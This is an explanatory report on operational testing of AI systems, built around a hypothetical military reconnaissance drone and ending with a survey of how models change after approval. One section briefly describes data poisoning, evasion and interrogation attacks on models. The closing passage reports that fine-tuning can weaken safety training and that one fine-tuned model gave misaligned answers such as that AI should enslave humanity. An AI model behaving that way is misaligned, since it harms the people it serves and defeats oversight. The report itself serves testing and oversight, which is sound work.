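# Operational testing of AI systems and whether one approval can cover later changes

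## What does operational testing decide, and what is being approved?

Operational test and evaluation (OT&E, or operational testing) means testing a whole system in realistic conditions, with typical users, to judge whether it does its job. The term comes from military procurement. *Title 10—Armed Forces* of the U.S. Code defines it as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" of whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. A hospital does much the same thing, under another name, when it tries out diagnostic software on its own wards before relying on it.

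The results inform an approval, a responsible authority's decision that the system may go into service. Testers can only test one version of a system, meaning one fixed combination of model, instructions, tools, stored data and surrounding software. This limit causes few problems for most equipment, because a truck, for example, will behave next year much as it did on the test track. But an AI system's developers may retrain or replace its model or change its settings, and some systems keep learning in use. The approval then remains in place even though the system has changed, and someone has to work out how much of the old evidence still applies.

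In a hypothetical case, an army buys a small reconnaissance drone with a camera. A machine-learning model flags anything in the video that it classifies as a military vehicle. An analyst at a ground station confirms or rejects each flagged image, and the confirmed sightings go to the commander. The drone carries no weapon. Soldiers test it in the spring, it passes, and the army puts it into service. In the autumn, the contractor retrains the model on new footage. The drone looks the same afterwards, but it may not find vehicles as well as it did in the test.

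### Developmental and operational testing

Most testing happens well before any soldier uses the drone. Developmental testing takes place during design and building, to find faults and check that the system meets its specification. Contractors and government engineers both do this work, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress. For the drone, engineers would run the model on stored images with known answers, count the vehicles it finds and the tractors it wrongly flags, and check that the video link works at the promised range.

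Only the government conducts operational testing. In these tests, a reconnaissance unit flies the drone over a training area where other soldiers have hidden vehicles under nets, whatever the weather, while analysts work an ordinary shift. The two kinds of test can easily give different results. A model that does very well on stored images may be little use in the field if it flags so many tractors that the analysts stop looking closely.

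The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes the usual, strict order of testing for Air Force aircraft. A system that fails developmental testing returns to the designers. One that passes moves on to operational testing, and if it fails there, it goes back a stage. If it passes, the service clears it for fielding, and some years later may declare "full operational capability", which marks the end of both development and testing. That last step depends on the product being finished, but AI developers train, evaluate and retrain in a cycle as conditions change. The committee concluded that a process that separates the two kinds of testing so cleanly fails for AI.

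The Pentagon has somewhat relaxed the separation between developmental and operational testing. *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Department of Defense instruction that governs this work (a separate manual covers AI), encourages operational testers to reuse data from developmental tests. But it requires them to review data they have already accepted if later hardware or software changes may have affected it. So even before approval, testers can't automatically apply a result from one configuration to a later one.

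### Effectiveness, suitability and survivability

Operational testers answer for three qualities, plus lethality where the system is a weapon. The definitions below follow the 2024 instruction.

*Operational effectiveness* is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions in the conditions it will face. For a reconnaissance unit, this includes whether it finds hidden vehicles soon enough for the commander to act.

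*Operational suitability* is the degree to which the army can put the system into field use and keep it there. It covers reliability, maintenance, safety, training, logistics and the fit between people and machine. If the drone needs a contractor's engineer every second day, it is unsuitable, even if its detections are accurate.

*Survivability* is how well the system and its users can withstand an attack and resume the mission. Attacks include jamming and hacking as well as gunfire. For example, a drone shows good survivability if it loses its radio link to jamming but flies home by itself and is back in the air within an hour.

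Effectiveness is a property of the unit equipped with the system, not of the software alone. The same model can be effective with experienced analysts but ineffective with tired or badly trained ones. An approval based on a finding of effectiveness therefore also depends on the unit's people and procedures.

### Why the tester is independent

The case for an outside tester rests on the incentives of programme managers, the officials who run the purchase of a system. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) describes these incentives in what its panel admitted was a slightly exaggerated sketch. Programme managers win promotion by getting a system to the next milestone, so even those acting in good faith have reason to keep to the schedule, leave deficiencies to be fixed later, and hold back unfavourable data that could delay or end the programme.

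Testing also involves judgement, and a few judgement calls can turn a fail into a pass. After a trial, a "scoring conference" of six to eight people, including representatives of the programme manager, decides which mishaps count as failures and which to leave out of the regular evaluation. If an analyst misses a truck because the display froze, for example, the conference has to decide whether the drone failed or only the tablet that the army happened to issue that week.

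Before 1971, the US military services' test bodies often answered to the organisations that developed the weapons. That year, Congress required the Pentagon to start reporting operational test results. The Deputy Secretary of Defense also told each service to assign operational testing to a command that was independent of both the developers and the eventual users and reported directly to the service's chief. Today the services' test agencies are the Army Test and Evaluation Command, the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force and the Air Force's operational test centre.

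The services were still evaluating their own systems in 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee their testing. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997) recounts that Congress acted on reports that conflicts of interest had led to inadequate tests and to new systems that performed poorly in the field. The President appoints the Director from civilian life with the Senate's consent. Under the U.S. Code, the Director is independent of every official responsible for acquisition, may take views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's clearance, and may only advise on developmental testing.

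The office has leverage because a major weapon programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed initial operational testing. The U.S. Code defines low-rate production as the minimum quantity needed to supply articles for the operational tests, set up a production base and permit an orderly increase in output. Other rules in the same title protect the test. The Director must approve the test plan, including its funding, in writing. The contractor's employees may take part only in roles they would also fill in combat. A study based entirely on computer modelling, simulation or programme documents does not count as an operational test for this purpose.

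These rules apply to major programmes. The hypothetical drone programme is probably too small to count as one, so the Army's test command would plan and run the trials, and the Director would get involved only if they decided to put the drone under the office's oversight.

In 1997 GAO looked at 13 weapon systems and found that the independent testing office had generally pressed for more testing, or more realistic testing, than the services proposed. In one case it insisted that the Army fly a company of older Apache helicopters alongside the new Longbow model in the same exercises. The Longbows recorded 300 instances of lethality and none of friendly fire, compared with 75 and 34 for the older Apaches. Without that comparison the Army would have had much weaker evidence that the new model was better, so a demanding tester can help a good system as well as hold up a bad one. Programme and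 service officials supported the office's independence, but often thought the extra testing wasn't worth the time and money.

A legally independent office also needs enough staff to make its own assessments. The National Research Council notes that a 1987 audit found the office had in many cases copied its assessments word for word from the services' own documents, and that its officials blamed understaffing. Staffing is a concern again because the office lost a large part of its civilian staff in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

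### The report, the fielding decision and the security authorisation

People who say that a military system "has been approved" may mean any of three things, and different officials are responsible for each.

The *test report* is an opinion. For a major programme, the Director must state whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that "the items or components actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. This wording, from the U.S. Code, refers to the articles tested, in the state they were in at the time, and does not cover later versions. The Secretary of Defense and the congressional defence committees receive the same report. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) says that the office has taken all its public reports off its website. The report grants no permission that could be revoked, but if the system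 changes or performs poorly, testers can run follow-on tests and write a new report.

The *decision to produce or field* is the actual approval. It belongs to a senior acquisition official, the milestone decision authority, who weighs the test results against cost, schedule and the threat. For a major programme, this official must by law wait for the Director's report before going to full production, but the report need not be favourable. GAO reported in 1997 that the Director's office could not ensure that only systems with proven effectiveness and suitability go forward. A service may even put a system into operational use before the final production decision, in which case the Director reports as soon as practicable afterwards. This arrangement is defensible, because a commander may sensibly prefer a flawed drone this month to a better one in two years, but it makes fielding weak evidence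 that a system passed its test. Only the acquisition officials and the commanders above the unit can reverse the decision, though the tester can warn them.

*Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) describes the *security authorisation*, usually an Authorization to Operate (ATO), as the federal government's formal mechanism for assessing and approving software systems. For each system, an authorising official decides whether the security risk of running it, to the organisation and to others, is acceptable. The possible decisions include a full authorisation, an authorisation with conditions, an interim authorisation for testing only and a denial, according to *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework*, a guide from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff.

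This permission has to be maintained. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 8510.01* (2014), since replaced by a newer edition, tied authorisation to "achieving and maintaining" an acceptable level of risk. Under *Cybersecurity Assessment and Authorization*, an undated process guide, every authorisation has an expiry date and stays valid only while assessment continues, so the authorising official can end it if the risk becomes unacceptable. The Pentagon is now going further. According to MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*, its new scheme replaces the older Risk Management Framework and relies on continuous monitoring to reach what the department's chief information officer calls a "constant ATO posture".

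When the contractor retrains the drone's model, the code, software libraries and network connections may all stay the same. The authorising official may then find nothing to object to, even though the new model misses every truck under snow. Conversely, the drone could lose its authorisation because of an unpatched flaw in the ground station while still finding vehicles as well as before. Even if someone renews the security authorisation every week, that is no evidence that anyone has checked detection performance since the spring.

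### What the approved version of the drone contains

To tell whether a system has changed, someone must first have written down what it was. The 2024 instruction from the Department of Defense requires initial operational tests of software to use the hardware and software intended for deployment, with representative network operations and cyber defences around them. For live-fire testing, in which testers attack the system or fire it at real targets, the instruction has a broader rule: include everything "that may influence the measured performance". That is a good rule for AI in general, where a small setting can matter as much as a large component. By that standard the drone's approved version consists of:

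- the detection model, down to the exact file of trained weights (the numbers that training produced);
- the confidence threshold above which the software flags a vehicle;
- the instructions that tell the system which types of vehicle to look for and which to ignore;
- the stored data, here a map and a library of reference images;
- the tools the system can call on, such as a service that converts a position in the image into map coordinates;
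- the camera and its internal software, the onboard computer, and the code that crops and sharpens each frame before the model processes it;
- the ground station's display and reporting software.

Lowering the threshold is a change of version even though the model is identical. So is a new camera lens.

The analysts, their training and working routine, the terrain and the season are conditions of the test and are not on the list. If the unit goes from one analyst per drone to one for every four drones, the version stays the same, but the spring trial becomes a poorer guide to what the unit can do. A reliable approval therefore records both the version and the conditions.

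The instruction defines the software for initial operational testing by "the implementation to date and the associated product roadmap". Testers can therefore consider planned upgrades when they design the trial, but they can test only what has been implemented so far.

### How AI companies' tests compare

Companies that build large general-purpose models also test them before release. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with scored answers), have people and other models try to provoke harmful behaviour, and check for dangerous abilities such as help with cyberattacks. Most of this resembles developmental testing, though the deliberate attacks partly resemble a survivability trial. Specialists write the test questions, and the nurses or claims clerks who will depend on the answers usually first use the model after release. The tests also usually leave out the real workflow, because customers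 add their own instructions, tools and data later, so the version a company tests is often one that no customer runs. Some companies give outside groups early access for testing, but generally by invitation and on the company's timetable, and the company itself decides whether to release the model. These gaps exist partly because a general-purpose model has no single mission, and so no obvious setting in which to test it. The nearest equivalent to the drone's spring trial would have to take place at the hospital or the insurer, with their own staff, after they had finished setting up the system.

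## How is a system that contains AI put through operational testing?

Since December 2024, the Department of Defense has had a separate manual, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), for operational and live-fire testing of systems that are autonomous or contain AI. Testers still judge effectiveness, suitability and survivability, as they do for other systems. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, because its drafters considered it the most mature area for this kind of testing. The hypothetical drone's vehicle detector is a typical supervised model, so the manual clearly applies to it.

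The manual requires testing to keep pace with the development of the model and to continue after fielding. The idea of continuous testing is older than the manual. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had recommended that the services make testing a continuous part of development, deployment and maintenance, and monitor how systems behave while they run. In 2023 the National Academies committee on Air Force AI endorsed that recommendation. It also urged the Air Force to name a general or senior civilian as its "champion" for AI testing, with enough authority and money to bring testing into each programme from the start.

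According to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, the department's manuals set out what testers must do and its guidebooks explain how. This is probably why the manual lists many things to measure but sets almost no required scores.

### Planning the trial

Testers first set the scope of the trial by assessing what a failure would do to the users and the mission, quantifying those risks where they can. For the drone, a missed vehicle could send a patrol into an ambush, while a false alarm would waste a few seconds of an analyst's time. The testers would therefore spend most of the flying hours where misses seem likely, such as along tree lines and over camouflage nets. If the army later passed the drone's sightings straight to an artillery battery, a false alarm could kill someone, and the same model would need a different and probably much larger trial.

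The test strategy must include a data card and a model card. A data card explains where a dataset came from and how people labelled it. A model card describes a model's purpose, its performance in various conditions and its limits. The strategy must also consider every model in the system, separately and together. Suppose the drone used one model to find objects and a second to distinguish military trucks from tractors. If each handled 90% of vehicles correctly and their errors were independent, the two together would get only 81% right.

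Testers also need the contractor's training data, trained model and training settings. Under the manual, they work with the programme manager to write this access into the contract, because an army has little bargaining power once it has signed. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published two months later, covers testing during development and also calls for testers to get involved early.

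### Who may see which data

The manual divides the data into four sets, with different rules of access.

| Dataset | Use | Who may see it | In the drone example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model learns from it. Nobody may use it to judge operational performance. | Developers and testers | Labelled video frames from past exercises |
| Validation | Developers use it to check learning and tune the settings of the training process. | Developers and testers | Other frames from the same exercises |
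| Test | Developers and testers measure the trained model on it. | Developers and testers | More frames, possibly from the same exercises |
| Independent test | Testers judge operational performance on it. | Testers, but not developers | Footage that the Army collects for the trial |

Testers may see everything. Developers are not allowed to see the independent test set, because a model can do well on images it has more or less memorised, and even honest developers who can see a test will tend to adjust their model until it passes.

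The independent test set must not share any items with the other three sets. At least for video, this rule is not enough to make the test set independent, because two frames taken half a second apart count as different items even if they show the same truck under the same tree. Careful testers would reserve whole flights, and preferably whole locations, for the independent test set.

The test set must also represent real operations and include faulty inputs, such as drone frames with mud on the lens or a broken video signal. Some scenes should be like those in the training data and others unlike them, to show how well the model performs when conditions change. Some of the images may be synthetic.

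The programme manager and the testers together appoint a "trusted agent", who helps to build and maintain the test data. The programme manager, who has an interest in a pass, therefore helps choose one of the people who look after that data. The testers then have to withhold the independent test set from the developers. Under the manual, this set is also expected to grow over time. That helps because if testers tell the contractor that the model misses trucks under snow, for example, the contractor can collect more pictures of them, and the old images become an easier test for the next version.

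### Testing the model alone

The manual leaves the content of these tests fairly open. For example, testers may feed the model random or corrupted inputs to find weaknesses (fuzz testing). They may also track its performance for bias and instability.

Training involves chance, so the same data can produce a somewhat different model each time the contractor runs the process. Even if the contractor retrains the drone's model on the same footage, the result is a new version that may miss vehicles the old one found.

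The test strategy must include measures such as accuracy, precision and recall, plus others that suit the mission. *Accuracy* is the percentage of all classifications that are correct. *Precision* is the share of flagged images that really contain a vehicle:

precision = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + false alarms)

*Recall* is the share of the real vehicles that the model flags:

recall = correct flags ÷ (correct flags + missed vehicles)

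Suppose the testers run the drone's model on 1,000 images, 100 of which show one military vehicle each. They lower the confidence threshold and run the same images again. They then restore the original threshold and run the model on 10,000 images from an emptier area, where again only 100 show a vehicle.

| Run | Correct flags | Missed vehicles | False alarms | Empty images not flagged | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
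|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 80 | 20 | 40 | 860 | 67% | 80% | 94% |
| Lower threshold | 95 | 5 | 95 | 805 | 50% | 95% | 90% |
| Original threshold, emptier country | 80 | 20 | 440 | 9,460 | 15% | 80% | 95% |

Accuracy is misleading here. A program that never flagged anything would score 90% on the first 1,000 images, the same as the model with the lower threshold, which finds 95 vehicles out of 100. Precision and recall are more useful, but improving one usually lowers the other. The lower threshold finds 15 more vehicles but produces 55 more false alarms, and whether that is worthwhile depends on the mission.

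The same model has the same false alarm rate in the emptier country, where it flags about 4.4% of the images without a vehicle. But so many more of the images there have no vehicle that more than five in six flags are wrong. A contractor could honestly report a precision of 67% to an army whose analysts will get 15%. To avoid this, the testers need to know roughly how common vehicles are where the drone will fly, and either build that proportion into the test set or correct for it afterwards.

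### Testing the model inside the drone, with the analysts

The manual requires testers to evaluate the model together with the system's other components and its users, on the planned hardware or in another suitable environment. A model that scores well on stored images may still fail on the drone, partly because contractors often train a model on powerful servers and then shrink it to fit a small onboard computer, which can change what it detects. Testers must consider the effects of this compression. They could use differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar programs and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. If the server's copy flags a truck in a frame and the drone's copy doesn't, compression may have made the model less accurate.

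Testers also have to work out the consequences of errors and describe any unexpected behaviour, including changes in a system that learns from the data it receives in use.

With the analysts, the testers examine:

- how much work the system can handle, how quickly it responds and how often it performs its task correctly;
- whether users can predict and interpret its behaviour, including when it is operating outside its expected limits;
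- whether they notice unexpected behaviour and react in time;
- whether the instructions and other support are good enough.

In the first row of the table, the analysts check 120 flagged images. Suppose they correctly confirm 76 of the 80 real vehicles and wrongly confirm 4 of the 40 false alarms. The unit's reports to the commander then have a precision of 95% and a recall of 76%. The analysts have greatly improved the precision, but they can't improve the recall because they only see what the model has flagged.

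With the lower threshold, they would have 190 images to check. If the extra work tired them so much that they confirmed only four in five real vehicles, they would again report 76 out of 95. The model's recall would have risen by 15 percentage points, but the unit's recall would not have changed. In its March 2025 recommendations, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recognised that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with operational performance. It favoured revising the measures repeatedly, as commercial AI developers do.

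Fatigue and trust are hard to measure. The manual calls for quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, but the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the Director's office, usually known as DOT&E, describes surveys as often the only way to evaluate workload, fatigue and frustration. Surveys seem a poor way to detect excessive trust, since an analyst who trusts the software too much is unlikely to realise it. The testers could instead insert known false alarms into the video and count how many the analysts confirm.

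### Simulation for rare and dangerous conditions

A two-week trial may not include a snowstorm, and deliberately flying forty drones into each other would be dangerous. For rare or dangerous conditions, the manual provides for simulation alongside the live trial. It uses the military's phrase "live, virtual, constructive", which means a mix of real people with real equipment, real people in simulators, and simulated people with simulated equipment. For example, testers can give real analysts at the drone's real ground station computer-generated video, then cut the radio link or blur the camera.

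Testers must also check how faithfully the simulation represents the system and its environment, and record the simulation's hardware and software versions. A faithful simulation is hard to achieve for image recognition. For example, generated snow may look convincing to a person but lack the glare and camera noise that confuse a detector, so the model could do better in the simulator than outdoors.

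A trial may not go ahead as planned if the programme lacks the resources to validate its simulations. In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E approved 87 individual test plans and 28 broader test strategies, but rejected one of each for this reason.

Testers might not need to simulate some of these cases if range rules were different. CNAS recommended that the Pentagon broaden its test safety policies to reflect the different risk to human life when a system has no crew. A drone that crashes on an empty range costs money, but no pilot is at risk. Rules that took this into account could let testers try more of the risky cases in live tests.

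### Attacks on the data and the model

An enemy can attack an AI system in ways that wouldn't work on a truck. The manual makes tests against such attacks compulsory as part of the survivability evaluation, and lists several types:

- *Data poisoning* means tampering with the data used in training, validation or testing. Someone might slip mislabelled images into the drone's training set, so that the model learns to ignore trucks with a certain marking.
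- *Evasion* means deceiving the finished system, for example with a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof.
- *Interrogation* means querying the system to get information out of it. An enemy who captured a drone could show it hundreds of pictures to learn what it fails to detect.
- *Extraction* means using AI techniques to retrieve specific information from data.

A flight trial is a good test of evasion, since the soldiers who hide the vehicles can try paint and decoys. It is unlikely to reveal poisoning, because a model trained to ignore one marking will perform normally until that marking appears, and the testers don't know which marking to try. They would have to inspect the contractor's data and how it was collected, which is another reason to secure access in the contract.

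### When is a test adequate?

A trial can run exactly to plan and still provide little evidence. The manual therefore requires testers to define criteria for adequacy. It suggests two kinds of measure but sets no thresholds for either.

Testers can measure how far the test data is from the training data. A common method is to use a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, then calculate the distance from each test image to the nearest training image. If almost all the test images are very close, the test mainly shows how well the model memorized its training data, but if they are all far away, the results won't show much about how it performs on ordinary missions.

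The mix of familiar and unfamiliar scenes can change the score considerably. Suppose the drone's test includes 100 vehicles, and the model finds 45 of the 50 in familiar-looking scenes and 35 of the 50 in unfamiliar ones. Its recall is 80%. If the testers had put 90 vehicles in familiar scenes and 10 in unfamiliar ones, the same model would have scored about 88%. It makes sense to report recall separately for familiar scenes (90%) and unfamiliar ones (70%).

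The other measure is how well the test data match the conditions of use, particularly whether features occur together in the test as they do in the field. Suppose three features matter for the drone: the ground (bare, grassy or snowy), the concealment (none, nets or trees) and the light (day or dusk). These make 18 combinations. A test set could contain plenty of snow and plenty of nets but no nets on snow, and a model that fails only on that combination would pass.

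With more features, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, so testers can settle for covering every pair of values. The drone example has 21 such pairs, and nine well-chosen combinations cover them all. The spring trial had no snow on the ground, so it could cover at most 16. This gap is serious if the army plans to use the drone in Norway but irrelevant if it will fly only in the Sahara, so nobody can judge whether a test is adequate without knowing where the system will be used. How well a passed test predicts the performance of a later version is a separate statistical question.

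Inadequate tests are common across the military. Of 26 evaluations that DOT&E reported on in fiscal 2025, it judged the testing adequate in 16, partially adequate in 6 and inadequate in 4, roughly in line with the previous nine years. The reasons included early fielding without any operational testing, too little data, unrealistic test ranges, and test articles that didn't represent the systems in the field. In 10 of its 28 system reports, the office lacked the data for a full assessment of effectiveness, suitability or survivability. These figures cover equipment from rifles to submarines. AI makes it harder to ensure that test articles represent fielded systems, because the two may differ only in a file of numbers that nobody can judge by looking at it.

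### Reporting and the record of versions

For the report, the manual only refers testers to the general rules. Its more important provisions for AI cover the test plan, which must record when, how and how often the developers train each model, whether they train it during the trial, and how any changes in performance relate to earlier tests.

If the drone's contractor installs a retrained model halfway through the spring trial, the flights before and after will have tested different versions, and combining their results would give a recall figure that describes neither. The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook warns that rapid changes of configuration make results hard to generalise. Such changes already affect tests of ordinary equipment. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* lists software and firmware updates among the test limitations for fiscal 2024.

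### What the manual requires after fielding

DOT&E's *FY 2024 Annual Report* (2025) concluded that dedicated operational tests alone are not adequate for systems as complex as AI. The manual accordingly gives both programme managers and testers duties that continue after the system enters service.

The programme manager must write a plan for maintaining the system, including criteria for when new operational or live-fire testing and new reports are needed. The test strategy must include a plan to monitor for changes in the design or the environment that may require more testing. It must also list the measures that testers will have to repeat as sensors, data sources and threats change.

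The test organisations must make it possible to detect data drift in good time. Data drift is a gradual change in the inputs, such as winter arriving in the drone's video. They must also support monitoring of the system in service. The manual's examples include automatic alerts, a means of disengaging the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode if performance becomes a problem.

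Under these rules, testers would have to support the evaluation of any change in effectiveness or suitability after the autumn retraining of the drone's model. The manual specifically mentions intentional model updates, but it doesn't require a new field trial for a retrained model or end the old approval. Whether either happens depends on the triggers, which each programme sets for itself. A cautious manager might choose any change to the model's weights, any new camera lens, and any month in which analysts reject more than half of the flags. A manager with a tight budget could choose triggers that rarely apply and still comply with the manual. Independent testers who objected to those triggers would have to do so while the plan was still a draft.

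### Generative AI, reinforcement learning and the manual's status in 2026

The manual doesn't apply to generative AI, to reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) or to "other advanced types of AI". Its drafters promised to update it when test procedures for these had matured. If the drone's contractor used reinforcement learning to train the autopilot, for example, the manual would cover the drone's vehicle detector but not the software that flies it. The manual isn't entirely consistent about excluding generative AI, because it requires test plans to allow for "hallucinations", which the glossary defines as nonsensical or unfaithful *generated* content.

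The general instruction and the U.S. Code still require operational testing of excluded systems wherever they would require it of any other equipment. But testers lack procedures designed for this kind of AI, even though the armed forces have already used it in war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in Operation Epic Fury. Central Command accessed Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the software company Palantir.

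The Pentagon doesn't appear to have revised or replaced the manual in 2026. Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* lists an April 2026 change to the main acquisition instruction, but still gives December 2024 as the date of the operational testing instruction to which the manual belongs. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense is now called, issued a new testing manual in February, *DoW Manual 5000.103* (2026), but it covers cyber testing during development. A revision of the AI manual seems likely, since DOT&E announced in March that it and its partners would "reexamine and overhaul" testing policy, guidance and manuals.

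### Trials of military AI so far

Detailed public results from formal operational tests of AI are hard to find, and the test office made them harder to find by removing its reports from its website. More is public about the Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of experiments with AI tools for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and assign weapons to targets.

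According to the Pentagon, the second experiment ran for two weeks in downtown Las Vegas in July 2025. Serving battle managers worked with companies and military software developers. CDO Magazine (2025) reported that seven teams designed small programs to match weapons to targets. The Pentagon presented the initial results as evidence that AI speeds up decisions. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that the AI sometimes made things up during the series of experiments.

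Real users took part in DASH, which is an important feature of an operational test. But the developers were building their tools during the event, so there was no fixed version to approve. Contractors' staff were also essential participants, and the law largely keeps them out of operational tests of major programmes. The experiment could show that such tools are worth developing, but not that any particular tool is ready for service. The same Air Force unit holds twice-yearly "capstone" events that come closer to an operational test. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that at the November 2025 event, the unit tested whether near-term AI tools improved the speed and accuracy of tasks such as replanning a mission already under way.

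A formal trial is harder to arrange when the software keeps changing. During fiscal 2024 the Air Force released a new version of its cloud-based command-and-control software every quarter, and planned an operational assessment to coincide with one of the releases. DOT&E's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* reports that the service's test centre postponed the assessment because the software was too immature. The postponement was probably sensible, since a trial of unfinished software wastes users' time. But with quarterly releases, even a trial that happens on time may cover a version that the Air Force will replace within three months.

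It's also uncertain how closely programmes follow the written rules. The manual requires testers to consider the department's five ethical principles for AI, under which systems should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In October 2026 GAO published an audit of AI projects, some of them for target recognition. Eisner (2026) writes in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials admitted the projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the office meant to oversee responsible use had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

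## How does an AI system change after approval, and how far does its behaviour move?

A programme's triggers for retesting only work if somebody notices that the system has changed. This is easy with the drone, because the contractor plans the autumn retraining and delivers a new file. But many adaptations, meaning changes after approval that can alter a system's behaviour, come without a delivery or an announcement, and some happen just because people use the system.

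### Eight kinds of change

The table sorts adaptations by how they come about, and also covers the case where only the system's surroundings change. The operator is the organisation that uses the system, such as an army or a hospital. The supplier is the company that provides the model. This is often a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers and answers requests over the internet.

| Change | Who starts it | Is there a distinct version to test? | Can the operator see it? |
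|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining and release of new weights | The developer | Yes, one for each release | Usually, if the operator has to install it |
| Learning during use | Ordinary use, through a process that the developer set up | Only if someone saves a copy at a fixed point | Rarely, except through the results |
| Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised dataset) by a customer | The customer, who is often the operator | Yes | Yes |
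| Replacement of the model by its supplier | The supplier | Yes, but customers may get no chance to test it first | Only if the supplier announces it or changes the model's name |
| Edits to instructions, tools or filters | The operator, the supplier or, in some agents, the system itself | Yes, if someone records the settings | Its own edits, but often not the supplier's |
| Growth of memory and retrieved documents | Users, and staff who add documents | Only if someone copies the whole store | It can usually read the contents, but can't easily predict their effect |
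| Compression, or a move to other hardware | The developer or supplier | Yes | On its own equipment, but rarely with a hosted model |
| New inputs or users, with the same model | People and events outside the system | No | Only by watching the inputs or the results |

A version includes stored data, so an assistant that saves notes about its users strictly speaking becomes a new version each time it saves one. Testers can't test every version, but they can test a copy from one moment. Someone then has to judge how much the later notes matter.

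Changes also accumulate. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) describe how developers of data-analysis agents edit prompts, add skills, redesign workflows and upgrade models, while some agents repeatedly revise themselves. Each new version may differ from the last in several ways, which makes it hard to tell which change caused a new fault.

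### Measuring how far behaviour has moved

Comparing two versions' scores on the same test can miss large changes in behaviour. Suppose the drone's old and new models each find 80 of the 100 vehicles in a test set, but the new model finds 10 that the old one missed and misses 10 that the old one found. Recall is the same, but the models disagree about 20 vehicles. If the 10 new misses are all snow-covered trucks, the update has made the drone worse for a unit in Norway.

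*RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for deploying language models safely, counts such disagreements directly:

disagreement rate = requests on which the two versions choose different outcomes ÷ all requests tested

An outcome here is a type of response, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. The new outcome may be better, so the figure is mainly useful for finding requests to review. It misses cases where both versions answer but only one is right, so testers need to score correctness as well.

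Language models choose their words partly at random, so even an unchanged version will sometimes give different answers to the same prompt. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, criticises studies of changing behaviour for usually ignoring this noise. If a model's rate of harmful answers rises from 0.4% to 0.9%, the model may have changed, or the rise could be due to chance. Kaplan proposes testing every version twice and measuring the difference between the two results before comparing that version with anything else.

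### Replacing one model with another

Replacing the model can greatly change a system's error rate, even when nothing else changes. Sun and colleagues cite an agent that tests scientific hypotheses and is supposed to accept no more than 10% of the false ones. Its false-positive rate was 8.2% with the model Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 78.0% with Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same company.

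Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) built the agent, called POPPER, and report the figures in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. A typical hypothesis is that a certain gene regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune-system protein. One part of POPPER designs an experiment on existing biological data. Another part writes the code and calculates a p-value, the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. POPPER then combines the evidence from several experiments and accepts the hypothesis if the combined evidence passes a threshold.

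To count false positives, the researchers shuffled the data to remove any real relationship and gave POPPER 50 hypotheses that it should not have accepted. On average, it accepted about 4 with Sonnet and 39 with Haiku. The researchers also tried other models, including OpenAI's o1, and a second set of hypotheses from six fields such as economics and sociology.

| Model inside POPPER | False positives, gene hypotheses | True gene hypotheses found | False positives, six fields | True hypotheses found, six fields |
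|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 8.2% | 58.0% | 10.3% | 63.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 78.0% | 83.5% | 23.0% | 84.4% |
| o1 | 3.1% | 33.6% | 9.1% | 65.4% |

Haiku found more of the true gene hypotheses, but only because it accepted most hypotheses, true or false. An operator who checked only whether the agent still found real effects would have thought the cheaper model an improvement. The o1 results show that findings from one task may not generalise. In the six fields, o1 was slightly better than Sonnet both at avoiding false claims and at finding true effects, but on the gene hypotheses it made fewer false claims and missed far more true ones.

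The statistical method limits false positives only if each experiment is relevant to the hypothesis and each p-value is correct. A weaker model breaks those conditions more often, and the formulas can't correct for this. The study compared models side by side rather than swapping them in a live service. It also used only 20 true gene hypotheses, and Haiku's results varied a good deal between runs. But the rise from 4 false claims to 39 is much too large to be due to chance.

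### Fine-tuning and safety behaviour

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Kaplan's review credits Qi and colleagues (2024) with showing that this can happen even when the new training data is harmless. Betley and colleagues later fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began giving alarming answers on unrelated subjects, such as that AI should enslave humanity. Such answers can be rare. When Dickson repeated the exercise in 2025 with nine open models, 0.68% of answers were misaligned, compared with 0.07% before.

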